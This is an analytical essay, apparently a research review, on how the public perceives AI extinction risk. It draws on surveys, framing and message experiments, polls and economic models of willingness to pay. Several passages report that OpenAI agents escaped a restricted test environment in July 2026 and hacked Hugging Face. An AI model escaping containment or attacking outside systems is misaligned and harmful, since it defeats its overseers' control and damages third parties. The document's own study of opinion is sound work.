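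The most common reason, that other priorities matter more, is harder to interpret. A person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction could still give this reason if they thought nuclear war was more likely or easier to prevent. The CAIS statement prompts such comparisons by naming pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that one or both were more serious. Others mentioned climate change. Younger respondents gave this reason much more often than older ones (43% against 28%), perhaps because many answers mentioned climate change and other progressive causes.

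People who said that AI was not a threat yet may have been ignoring a distant event, as the theory of psychological distance would suggest. Many of them treated AI's present limits as reason enough not to worry now. But they may have assumed that there would be time to act once AI became more capable, which is also a judgment about how events are likely to unfold.

The explanations cannot show how common neglect is, because people who neglect a risk are unlikely to say so. Someone who feels nothing about extinction would more likely write that other problems are more important, and might sincerely believe that this was their reason. But the survey does establish that many sceptics have an opinion about whether AI could cause extinction, rather than just failing to react to the word "extinction".

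Only about ten of the 342 people mentioned science fiction, though films could have influenced others without their noticing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2013 argument by the British astronomer Martin Rees that so many "end of the world" Hollywood productions may make it hard to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen. If so, takeover imagery might cause disbelief rather than the fear that other critics expect.

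### Explaining what AI is

People's views on whether AI could escape human control depend partly on what they think AI is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people first defined AI in their own words. Some described a process of computation, while others described a sentient, autonomous being. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read one of five definitions. People who read either of the two most effective definitions focused less on AI as something sentient. One called AI a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data, and the other added that it has no awareness or consciousness like a human's.

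The definition at the start of a survey could therefore affect how people react to a warning of extinction. Bingaman and colleagues told everyone in their Skynet experiment that AI involves computers that can think for themselves. A machine that thinks for itself sounds more capable of a takeover than one that finds patterns in data, so respondents might believe a stated probability after reading the first definition but find the same probability absurd after reading the second. The pilot did not ask about extinction, so this is a guess.

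FrameWorks Institute's three main experiments, with 7,867 American adults, tested ways of explaining AI and its biases. One message, for instance, was that AI can amplify bias in society. The institute recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias. That advice may be sound for communicating about bias, but none of the messages warned of extinction, so the experiments aren't evidence that such warnings fail. They also took place between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had much experience of chatbots.

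### Extinction headlines and the finite pool of worry

Many critics of extinction warnings have the opposite fear, that people will take the warnings seriously and neglect the harms AI already causes. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* names wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and argues that preventing present suffering should come first. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

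In a 2006 paper, Weber discusses the finite pool of worry, a psychological idea that would support this fear. If people can worry only so much, more concern about one risk means less about another. Agar and Vilaça rely on a similar idea when they argue that Skynet draws worry away from climate change.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*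 so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the extinction headlines' effects that are most relevant to the finite pool.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
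| Capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The top row counts against the claim that people ignore warnings of extinction. A few headlines raised the rating by 6% or 7% of the scale's range, and both effects remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for many comparisons. When participants in the third experiment answered on a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was no longer significant after the correction.

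In the first experiment, ratings of present harms rose along with ratings of existential harm. If people had a fixed amount of worry, the ratings of present harms should have fallen. Reading about extinction may instead have made people more suspicious of AI in general.

Only the second experiment gives the critics some support. People who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small rise instead. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so any fall is probably no more than about 2% of the scale's range. The two results differ by more than chance would normally produce, but Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and one or two such discrepancies are to be expected among that many. Extinction headlines probably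 don't greatly reduce how seriously people take present harms.

These ratings are an imperfect test of the finite pool of worry, because respondents could give every harm a high score. Worry might still be limited when people have to choose which problem to read about, donate to or mention to a politician. Critics are also concerned about the attention of journalists and legislators, which a survey of the public can't measure. The published results compare different harms from AI, so they don't test whether fear of AI reduces worry about climate change.

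Participants thought AI was much less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and thought existential harm was less likely. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says this shows that people are much more worried about present risks, but the three main ratings did not measure worry. Someone who is terrified of extinction but considers it unlikely would give the same capability and likelihood ratings as someone who never thinks about it.

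More strangely, participants on average rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of present harms such as bias and misinformation. The numbness Slovic describes could explain this, since people who feel little about billions of deaths might not rate them as worse than a familiar problem. But the scale's upper limit may also have kept extinction from scoring higher, and people who find a scenario absurd may give it a low score without imagining that it has happened. The American voters whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed did rate existential scenarios as worse than other harms, so numbness is not universal.

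The experiments did not compare abstract headlines with vivid ones, or vary a stated probability.

### A contest between messages

Campaigners usually need people to act, and warnings of extinction may be worse at prompting action than at changing opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

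In its simplest form, the score from such a test is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Jobs was the theme with the highest average score, and children also scored very well. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose between messages is better than ordinary ratings at separating messages they would all call important, but it measures only relative appeal. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero and some theme must score below that. If everybody found the jobs messages slightly more compelling than the extinction messages, extinction could lose almost every comparison even if its messages would have persuaded nearly as many people to sign a petition. The paper's conclusion that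 abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action" therefore goes too far. The test didn't ask anyone to sign anything, and it had no control group who saw no message.

The low score could also come from people paying careful attention to probability. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy jobs, and gives extinction a 5% chance, may well find the jobs message a better reason to act.

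It is unclear whether the extinction messages did badly because they were abstract. The paper describes existential risk as abstract and diffuse, but that describes the theme and not necessarily the wording. The messages used several tactics, including warnings of risk, appeals to consensus and emotional storytelling, so a theme's average can combine plain messages with vivid ones. All the messages were of similar length, and one about mental health had only 14 words, enough for a striking phrase but hardly for a scene. That message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, used storytelling and did so badly that it lowered its theme's average. A vivid extinction message could have failed in the same way, by seeming silly or remote. Ward's team found a small advantage for stories about a single victim, but those texts were much longer.

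Abstraction doesn't explain the results for other themes well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although few Americans have any experience of such weapons, while messages about inequality, which many people live with, did poorly. International tensions at the time may have helped the messages about weapons, according to the paper. People may also find a catastrophe more convincing when the message specifies how it would happen.

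All four authors work in advocacy, communications or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which ran the research, one at the agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand regulation and believe the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look unpersuasive. But they use the test to support a strategy they recommend. Three messages are also too few to represent everything a campaigner might say about extinction.

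A British trial seems to have reached a similar result with a stronger design. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur who favours regulation, reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not the percentages of people who would act, and the index may make small differences in willingness look large. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

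Social Change Lab had prepared for experiments with eight conditions, according to its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the British trial used eight, each group had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups.

Worried people may still be unwilling to act because they see nothing useful to do. The post argues that people are moved by harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. Residents can stop a data centre at a planning meeting, but it is much less obvious how a signature would prevent extinction. The post also compares about 300 people at a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison exaggerates the difference because marching takes far more effort than signing.

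Extinction may be easier to take seriously when it comes at the end of a longer argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. A case for safety guardrails that appealed to both sides began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, before turning to future catastrophes. Such an incident gives people some of the concrete experience that Weber thought they lacked with climate change. It happened after the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and the Seismic test, so people might now react more strongly to the same warnings. The focus groups can't establish this, because Engagious reports no comparison with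 people who heard the catastrophe warning alone.

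## What polls show about extinction and regulation

National polls rarely give people a probability of an AI catastrophe. They can show how many people worry about extinction or want AI regulated, but not whether those answers would change if experts put the chance at 0.1% instead of 10%. Even the number of worried people is hard to establish, because it depends heavily on the question asked.

### American polls in September 2026

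In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September for the news organisation Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

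The wording could account for the ten-point gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can easily be "somewhat concerned" about something that could potentially happen, since any probability above zero fits that description. The same person might rate the risk as small, or might call it moderate because "risk" can refer to the size of a harm as well as its likelihood.

Answers about policy varied even more:

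| Policy (September 2026) | Support |
|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (one of four options on pace) | 30% |
| Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% |
| Make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% |
| Establish guardrails for AI (very or somewhat important) | 91% |

The 48% comes from the Politico poll, in which 31% wanted development to continue and the rest did not know. The other figures come from Quinnipiac, whose question about pace also let people choose to slow development down, and 47% did. Some people who would choose a pause over continuing probably prefer a slowdown when it is offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. More people chose Quinnipiac's option to stop,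 perhaps because the stop would last only until someone had checked that the systems were safe.

Bans on particular kinds of AI have drawn more support than a general pause. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which has tracked American opinion since 2021, found 63% support in 2023 for banning AI smarter than humans. In its latest wave, from November and December 2024, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative*). Most people do not think they use such systems today, so a ban would seem to take little away from them, whereas a general pause might affect products they like.

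### Why the 2023 polls disagreed

In 2023, pollsters reported that anything from a tenth to nearly a half of Americans thought extinction by AI was reasonably likely.

| Time limit in the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | "Moderately likely" or more | 9% |
| 50 years | "Moderately likely" or more | 22% |
| None | "Somewhat likely" or more | 44% |
| None | Agreement that AI is "likely to cause human extinction" | 47.9% |

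The first two figures are from an April poll of 2,444 adults by Rethink Priorities, the third is from YouGov, and the last is from the AIMS data that Bullock and colleagues analysed. Extending the time limit from 10 years to 50 more than doubled the share within a single poll, so much of the remaining gap could come from removing the limit. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2400 should answer yes to YouGov's question but no to those from Rethink Priorities.

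People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. This may have raised the AIMS figure, but probably not by much, because YouGov asked directly how likely extinction was and got nearly the same result. The way AIMS counts answers could explain the small difference. Pauketat and colleagues count "somewhat agree" as agreement and exclude people with no opinion. If the 47.9% follows the same rule and, for example, 10% of people had no opinion, only about 43% of the whole sample agreed.

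The source of the respondents also affects the results. Rethink Priorities recruited its sample through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,510 people from Prolific and 1,099 from panels designed to represent the country. The Prolific group saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on sentient AI, 9 points fewer than in the other group. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI didn't explain most of the gap, so adjusting for demographics, as Rethink Priorities did, may not have removed the bias. If the bias was also about 9 points in 2023, it would account for roughly a third of the difference between 22% and 47.9%.

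Rethink Priorities produced two results that look contradictory. According to its June 2023 report, an estimated 66% of Americans in April considered extinction by AI "not at all likely". In the June poll, 2,407 adults gave a percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and the average was 26%.

The June report gives no time horizon for the 66% who answered "not at all" likely, but the figure probably comes from the 10-year question. Over 50 years, 78% thought extinction at most slightly likely, so a 66% share for "not at all" would leave only 12% for "slightly". Over 10 years, the same subtraction leaves 25%, which is more believable.

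A longer horizon can turn a negligible chance into a substantial one without any change of mind. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction is 2% in every decade. They could reasonably call it "not at all likely" in the next 10 years. Yet the chance of extinction between 2023 and 2100 would be

1 − 0.98^7.7 ≈ 14%,

which is close to the median answer of 15% in June.

The average was higher than the median because the answers were heavily skewed. If five people answered 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%, they would match the June poll's average of 26%, median of 15% and most common answer of about 1%, but a headline reporting that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would not describe any of them. The percentage format probably raised the answers too, since people in another survey gave far lower estimates in the form "1 in X".

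Questions about regulation have been just as sensitive. Rethink Priorities describes a January 2023 poll by Monmouth University in which 55% favoured a federal agency for AI, modelled on the one that approves drugs, and 41% opposed it. Rethink Priorities' own poll in April used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which might be expected to frighten people. Its respondents were gloomier, and 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 31% in April. But fewer of them supported an agency, so the frightening description does not seem to have increased support for regulation. The comparison is loose, because the polls used different samples and ChatGPT had become much better known between them.

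### Wanting regulation without expecting extinction

Rethink Priorities' April poll shows most clearly that people can support regulating AI without thinking extinction is likely. In the poll, 70% wanted a regulator and 51% wanted a pause, but only 22% thought extinction within 50 years was even moderately likely, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Even if everyone in that 22% wanted a regulator, at least 48% of adults (70 − 22) wanted one without thinking extinction even moderately likely. For a pause, the minimum is 29%.

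Most respondents also agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction risk (59% agreed and 26% disagreed in June). The results were almost the same when Rethink Priorities asked whether people supported or opposed the statement (58% and 22%), so they did not depend on the word "agree". Yet the most common estimate of the risk was about 1%.

People may want AI regulated for reasons other than extinction, so their support for regulation doesn't show that they ignore how likely extinction is. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In an early 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race. According to CBS News, fear for jobs was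 especially pronounced among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. A Pew Research Center survey covered in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that many people want rules for AI companies without being worried about human survival. In the poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, while 73% were concerned about survival and 27% were not concerned or gave no answer. Even if everyone in the 73% supported the standards, the other 13 points of support must have come from the 27%, which means at least about half of that group supported them.

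People who have extinction in mind may also think a small chance of it is enough to justify a pause. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the Politico poll, points out that someone unsure how likely a catastrophe is can consistently want a pause until safety measures exist. But at least 15% of Americans in that poll saw a moderate or greater risk and did not support a pause, since 63% saw such a risk and only 48% wanted a pause. They may have doubted that a pause would work, or feared that China would not join it. CBS News found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

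Polls of this kind can't measure how support for regulation changes with the stated probability of extinction, because everyone answers under the same conditions. A poll that mentions no probability could show 70% support for a regulator in two countries where people respond to probability differently. In one country, support would be 70% whether experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 10%, while in the other it would be 50% at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one.

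Within its April poll, Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction was more likely were more supportive of a pause. They were also somewhat more supportive of a regulator, but that relationship was not robust. The weaker link could mean that likelihood matters little to people who want a regulator. It could equally be due to the proposal, since an agency would also deal with everyday harms, while a pause on advanced research is aimed more directly at the systems that might cause a catastrophe. The analysis also held daily worry constant. If believing extinction is likely makes people worry, and worry makes them want regulation, this method hides part of the belief's effect.

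Comparisons between age groups show the opposite pattern. Younger adults thought extinction by AI more likely than older adults did, yet the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, and people aged 18 to 24 disagreed most often with the CAIS statement. This is probably because age groups differ in other ways, such as how much they like new technology and how urgent they think climate change is.

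Daily worry about AI was more closely related to general expectations of harm than to belief in extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses are easier to imagine than extinction, which would support the claim that extinction is too abstract to worry people. Its other explanation is that a question about whether AI will do more harm than good covers everything people dislike about AI, so it should predict worry better than a question about a single outcome.

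The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In a YouGov poll from the same period, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, while in Rethink Priorities' poll only 28% worried a fair amount or more about any negative effect of AI. Rethink Priorities notes that people may call themselves concerned because they think extinction is likely, because it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious. Only the anxiety is the strong emotion that Sunstein blames for probability neglect. The low level of daily worry suggests that in 2023 few Americans were frightened enough for his explanation to apply, at least when nothing had just reminded them of the danger.

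### What people mention without a prompt

Few people surveyed in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands named AI as a likely cause of human extinction, which suggests that images of a takeover don't dominate their thinking about the subject. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a Rethink Priorities survey of 1,452 adults, in which an estimated 9% named AI among the three most likely causes, in a category that also included robots. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked an open question and found similar shares, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

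When YouGov gave Britons a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% picked robots or AI. In a later survey that asked people to write down threats without a list, 9% named AI. The list's real effect may be larger than that difference, because most people in YouGov's poll seem to have picked only two threats, while nearly everyone in the later survey wrote down three. AI therefore made up 8% or 9% of the choices from the list and roughly 3% of the written answers. Fewer people chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it unprompted (58%).

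Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it listed as an option reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. There is a hint of this second explanation in the April 2023 poll. Americans guessed on average that 18% of the population thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Some people may have attributed to others a belief they did not want to admit. They may also have guessed badly, since few people have practice estimating public opinion.

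Another British poll, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, asked what people first thought of when AI came up. In the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, 18% said risks to humanity's survival and 50% said effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures were essentially the same as in an earlier round, even though AI companies and politicians were talking about extinction a great deal that week. The results do not exclude probability neglect, because people who rarely think of Skynet unprompted could still disregard the probability just after seeing a picture of it. But they make it unlikely that most people think of such a picture whenever they hear about AI.

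### Before and after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together during a test to escape their restricted environment and attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shortly before, analysts at the American magazine The Argument had predicted that public opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real, though one of them feared that it would take a crisis.

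Opinion had been fairly steady until then. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 47% in June 2025 and 26% in December 2022. When YouGov (2025) asked how people felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". YouGov (2026) repeated the question thirteen months later, around the end of March, and got the same two figures.

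No pollster seems to have published results for the same extinction question from just before the attack and soon after it. The closest comparison is a Quinnipiac University Poll question about everyday life. In late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since its poll of 30 March. An attack on a company's computers may not have altered anyone's daily life, so people could easily have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to this question.

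YouGov also asks, but less often, how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| September 2026 | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The first two rows are from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and its repeat that November. The third is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports a survey with the same wording. The last is from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

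If moderates fall between liberals and conservatives, about half of Americans are now concerned. That would be only slightly more than in April 2023, but well above the 36% of late 2024. Much of the rise may have come during 2026. Early that year, 41% feared that a technology would end the human race, and they should have included nearly everyone who feared that AI would. But people are not always consistent, and naming AI may bring to mind a danger that the word "technology" does not.

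Even a rise during 2026 could not be attributed to the attack alone. By mid-September, current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a slowdown in an essay published the day before the Politico poll began.

The rise was also almost entirely among liberals, since YouGov found similar levels of concern among liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) in 2023. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. A frightening event or evidence that AI is dangerous should worry people on both sides, so political loyalties seem to have affected how people interpreted the news or which news they saw. However, The Blaze reports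 that the most pessimistic answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, was equally common on the left and the right (17%).

Suppose a later poll did show a clear jump in concern after July. Critics might call it a reaction to a vivid story about rogue machines. But the attack was also evidence about likelihood, because it showed that AI agents could cooperate, break out of a test and harm an outside company. In Agar and Vilaça's terms, it gave people an intrinsic reason to worry as well as a memorable story. The equation for the invented ratings shows why a poll cannot separate the two:

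change in concern = change in a + b × change in log₁₀(p)

Here p is each person's own estimate, because nobody gave them a number. With a slope of 15, concern rises by 10 points if people raise their estimate from 1% to about 4.6%. It also rises by 10 points if their estimate stays at 1% but the story adds that much fear at every probability. The poll records only the 10-point rise, so it can't show whether b has changed, as the claim about probability neglect requires.

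Surveying the same people again could separate the first two explanations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a suitable panel. It interviewed 1,320 adults about AI between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, so the interviews ended just before the public could have learned who was responsible. If panel members had estimated the chance of extinction in those interviews and did so again in the autumn, researchers could check whether concern rose among people whose estimates stayed the same. A rise would point to fear or vividness, because these people did not think a catastrophe had become more likely.

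## When ignoring the stated probability is reasonable

A person who gives the same answer about an AI law whether the stated probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10% may have used the number correctly and found that it made no difference, or may have had a good reason to set it aside. The critics treat this flat response to probability as a mistake.

### Thresholds

Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the expected benefit of the rule is

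0.5 × p × 1,000 = 500p.

The rule is worth having when 500p is greater than 1, or when p is above 0.2%. The benefit is 5 at a stated probability of 1% and 100 at 20%. Someone who supports the rule at both probabilities is therefore being consistent, and gives the same answers as someone who ignored the probability.

People's thresholds differ. Anyone who thinks the rule costs 10 units instead of 1 has a threshold of 2%, and should oppose the rule at 1% and support it at 20%. In a large sample, support should rise by the share of people whose thresholds lie between the two stated probabilities. If it does not rise, people may have ignored the number, or hardly anyone may have a threshold in that range. The second explanation is quite plausible for extinction, because people who think the loss would be immense have very low thresholds, and people who think regulation would not reduce the risk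 have no reason to support it at any probability.

Takeover imagery could also make yes-or-no answers less sensitive to the stated probability by lowering the threshold for saying yes. If a picture makes the catastrophe seem ten times worse, the threshold in the example drops from 0.2% to 0.02%. A person who would have said no at 0.1% and yes at 10% now says yes to both. In an experiment, this would look like a weaker response to probability, even though the person is still multiplying the probability by the loss.

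A threshold does not justify paying the same amount at every probability. The most worth paying for the rule in the example rises from 5 units at 1% to 100 at 20%, so a person who offers 5 both times is undervaluing it at 20%. Priorities should also change with the probability. If nuclear war has a 5% chance and would be as bad and as preventable as an AI catastrophe, AI should rank below it at 1% and above it at 20%.

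### How much an economic model would pay

Economists have worked out how far willingness to pay should change with the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can give up a fixed share of consumption every year, for ever, to make advanced AI safe. In their main example, safe AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. For other immediate risks, their equations reduce to

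share given up = 1 − e^(−20.76p),

with p written as a fraction, so that 10% is 0.1.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk each year for ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, that each extra dollar removes less than the one before, and that people care only about their own lives. The table combines the two models. Jones gives the figures for 0.1% and 1%, and the other two come from his equation.

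| Risk of extinction | Most worth giving up (Growiec and Prettner) | Best amount to spend (Jones) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% of consumption | nothing |
| 1% | 18.7% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 10% | 87.5% | about 40% |
| 20% | 98.4% | about 46% |

In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner would give up about 40 times as much to avoid an AI catastrophe when its probability is 10% as when it is 0.1%. Above 10%, the amount hardly grows because the planner can't give up more than it has. A survey that compared 10% with 20% could therefore get nearly the same response at both probabilities, even from people who reason well. The same response at 0.1% and 10% would be much harder to defend.

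In Jones's model, there is also a threshold of about 0.24%, and when the risk is below it, even the first dollar spent on reducing the risk would do more good elsewhere. Above the threshold, the best amount to spend rises by about 7.5 percentage points of GDP each time the risk doubles, from 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% to 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. In the logarithmic formula, concern also rises by the same amount each time the risk doubles, so people whose concern follows that pattern are not necessarily making a mistake.

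In Jones's account, the value of safety rises in proportion to the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and avoiding a 0.1% chance is worth $10,000. But spending on safety rises more slowly than the risk, because people buy the cheapest reductions in risk first and miss each further dollar of consumption they give up more than the last.

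The amounts depend heavily on other assumptions. At a risk of 1%, the optimal spending in Jones's model falls from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3% if a life is valued at $5 million. It rises to 29.5% if people value one future generation as much as themselves. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

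Growiec and Prettner's results depend most on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They measure this with a number called θ. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. This matters most for whether to build advanced AI at all:

| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction at which the planner builds AI | Decision at 0.1% | Decision at 10% |
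|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | build | build |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | build | don't build |
| 2 | about 0.001% | don't build | don't build |

Only the planner in the middle row makes a different decision at 0.1% than at 10%. The other two look insensitive to probability because one tolerates large risks and the other tolerates almost none.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support. But the limit of 0.28% also depends on how well off people already are. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which is implausibly high. At that level, welfare is already at 99.5% of its ceiling before AI adds anything, so the planner has almost nothing to gain. If people consume 50 times the minimum instead, the same equations give a limit of about 9%.

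With θ at 1, the same correction lowers willingness to pay to 75% of consumption at a 10% risk, 13% at 1% and 1.4% at 0.1%. The planner would still pay more than fifty times as much at 10% as at 0.1%. Slower growth or a different discount rate also changes the amounts, but willingness to pay still rises with the risk. At a 10% risk, the planner would give up 71% of consumption if AI raised growth to only 5% a year, and 81% if the discount rate were 5%.

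### Doubting the number

People may respond weakly because they do not believe the number. Take someone whose own estimate is 5% and who gives the survey's figure a weight of one tenth. After reading 1% or 50%, their new estimates are

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

The stated probability has grown fiftyfold, but the estimate has only doubled. With stated probabilities of 0.1% and 10%, the new estimates would be about 4.5% and 5.5%. If this person's concern rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in their own estimate, it will be 1.3 points higher after reading 10% than after reading 0.1%, compared with 30 points higher for someone who fully believed the stated probabilities.

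In *Prospective Reference Theory*, Viscusi (1989) proposed that people generally treat the probabilities they are given in experiments as imperfect information. He used this to explain several apparent errors, including giving small chances too much weight. Experiments by Johannes Jaspersen, Christian König-Kersting and Marc Ragin support the theory, according to LMU's *New Publication in Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* (2026). In *Risk perception learning and willingness to pay to reduce heart disease risk*, people who received information about heart disease combined it with their earlier estimates in a broadly rational way.

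Those earlier estimates drew on knowledge people have about their own health that an average figure leaves out. Nobody has comparable private knowledge about extinction by AI, and typical estimates of its probability can differ by a factor of 600,000 depending on the answer format. Keeping a personal estimate of 5% is therefore hard to justify.

Doubting the survey's figure is easier to justify because experts disagree so much. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Others put the chance of doom below 0.01%. A reader who knows this has good reason not to move their own estimate far towards any one number.

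Pictures might weaken people's response to the stated probability by making them doubt it more, rather than by frightening them. A still from *The Terminator*, for example, may make the source of the number look unserious. Doubt that is the same with and without pictures could not explain the difference, because it should weaken both responses equally. Suppose people whose own estimate is 5% give the stated probability a weight of one half without the picture and one tenth with it. Raising the stated probability from 0.1% to 10% would then increase their concern by 7 points without the picture but only 1.3 with it, even though their concern still followed what they believed.

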